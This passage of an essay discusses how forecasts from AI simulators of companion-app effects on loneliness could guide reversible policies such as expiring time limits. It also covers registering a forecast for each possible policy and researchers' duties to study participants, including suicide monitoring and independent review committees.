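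Precaution makes most sense when the harm can't be undone. A company can quickly remove a harmful feature, but its users can't as easily repair friendships they have neglected for three years, and nobody can reverse a suicide. A cautious regulator might therefore use the upper end of the forecast instead of the mean. In Vivalt's study, choosing the top tenth of effects by the model's 90th percentile instead of its mean changed between 21 and 40 per cent of the selections.

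Basing precautions on a raw forecast gives bad simulators more influence. The 90th percentile of the forecast is 0.39 SD when the simulator's error spread is 0.15, and 0.58 SD when the spread is 0.30. Combining the forecast with the prior first avoids this, because the 90th percentile is then 0.17 SD with the better simulator and 0.14 SD with the worse one. Anyone taking precautions also has to consider the people who would lose a companion that helps them, including those with nobody else to talk to.

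Reversible measures with review dates suit most of these decisions because they don't require anyone to trust the simulator for long. The company could introduce its one-hour default in January 2028 and let it expire after the 12-month results unless the estimated effect is at least 0.05 SD, or 1 point. At that estimate, the chance of harm above 0.1 SD is almost exactly 25 per cent, the break-even point. If the limit proves unnecessary, the company pays for less than a year of it instead of three. Further reviews would follow the 24- and 36-month waves.

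Automatic expiry is important because few officials want to be responsible for removing a safety measure. California's toy ban already expires automatically, on 1 January 2031. That is the day after the deadline for resolving the running example, although a cohort of adults would provide very little evidence about toys. Suicide protocols should not expire automatically, because a small average gap in loneliness is no reason to remove them.

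A therapist can use the same approach with one patient. He can ask whether she has seen less of her friends since she started using the companion, rather than advise her to quit because of a forecast about the average user. They can then agree on two weeks of lighter use and a date to discuss how it went.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Suppose the forecast of a 4-point gap is published in 2027, the main companies respond with time limits, and the gap in 2030 is 1 point. The forecast may have been right about a world without limits, but it will score badly. Publicity can also widen the measured gap if participants read that companions make people lonely and begin to interpret their own feelings that way.

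Sealing the forecast prevents both problems, but a forecast meant to guide policy has to be public, or at least available to the people who make the decision. The remedy is to register one forecast for each policy that might be in place. In this invented example, the policy is a default time limit for British adults on 1 January 2029.

| Of the three most used companions, how many have the limit | Forecast gap at 36 months |
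|---|---|
| None | 4.0 points |
| One | 3.5 points |
| Two or three | 3.0 points |

The rows cover every possibility, so exactly one of the three forecasts will receive a score. The forecaster should name the three products, or a rule for choosing them, at registration. Laws that differ by place can help resolve more than one row. For example, New York will forbid chatbots from posing as a teenager's friend from January 2027, and researchers could use cohorts there and in a state without such a law to test forecasts for both policies.

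These forecasts don't show a policy's effect. Legislators may introduce limits only if the early waves look bad. Users with limits could then be 5 points lonelier than the comparison group, and users without them only 3 points lonelier, even though the limits helped. Forecasts of 5 and 3 points would both be accurate, and a careless reader would conclude that limits cause loneliness. A company could avoid this by turning the limit on for a random half of its new users. Both forecasts could then be scored, and the difference between the two halves would show the effect of the limit.

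### Duties to participants

Researchers who only observe companion users did not cause those users' exposure, and ending the study would not stop it. But they can't simply watch people come to harm to see whether a forecast was right. In the Tuskegee study, American health officials observed men with syphilis for decades and withheld treatment that would have helped them.

A cohort team's most urgent duty is to individual participants. If a questionnaire asks about suicidal thoughts, someone has to read the answers promptly, without waiting for the next analysis, and offer help to anyone in crisis. California requires operators of AI companions to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. A cohort team should do at least the same, and explain at enrolment when it would break confidentiality.

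To detect harm visible only in group averages, the team needs an independent monitoring committee that sees the results of every wave. A suitable warning sign is a rise in loneliness of 20 points or more. If 800 people in each group answer and 10 per cent of the comparison group have such a rise, a difference of 5 percentage points between the groups is about three standard errors. Trial monitors often use a threshold around that level, because repeated checks would otherwise produce false alarms. The committee could reasonably investigate a smaller difference, since a false alarm usually does less damage than missing a real harm.

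If the committee believes the harm is real, the team should tell participants what it has found and how sure it is, and inform the companies and the regulator. It should do so even though the warning may change the 36-month result by leading people to use their companions less. The team should record the date of the warning, and forecasters can register in advance what they expect to happen if the team issues one.

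A simulator forecast alone justifies much less. Telling a participant that a computer model predicts she will become severely lonely could frighten her needlessly, especially since digital twins predict individuals poorly. But if a sealed forecast gives a high chance of serious harm, the forecaster should show it to the committee immediately, and the registration should allow this. The committee can then add questions, run a survey earlier or look more closely at the people the forecast identifies as vulnerable.

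Researchers should be held to a stricter standard when they influence companion use themselves. A team that gives a random half of the cohort free subscriptions is partly responsible for the effects. It should tell those participants about any credible forecast of serious harm before they accept, and stop offering subscriptions if an early wave supports the forecast, even if the evidence would be too weak to justify restricting companions for everyone else.
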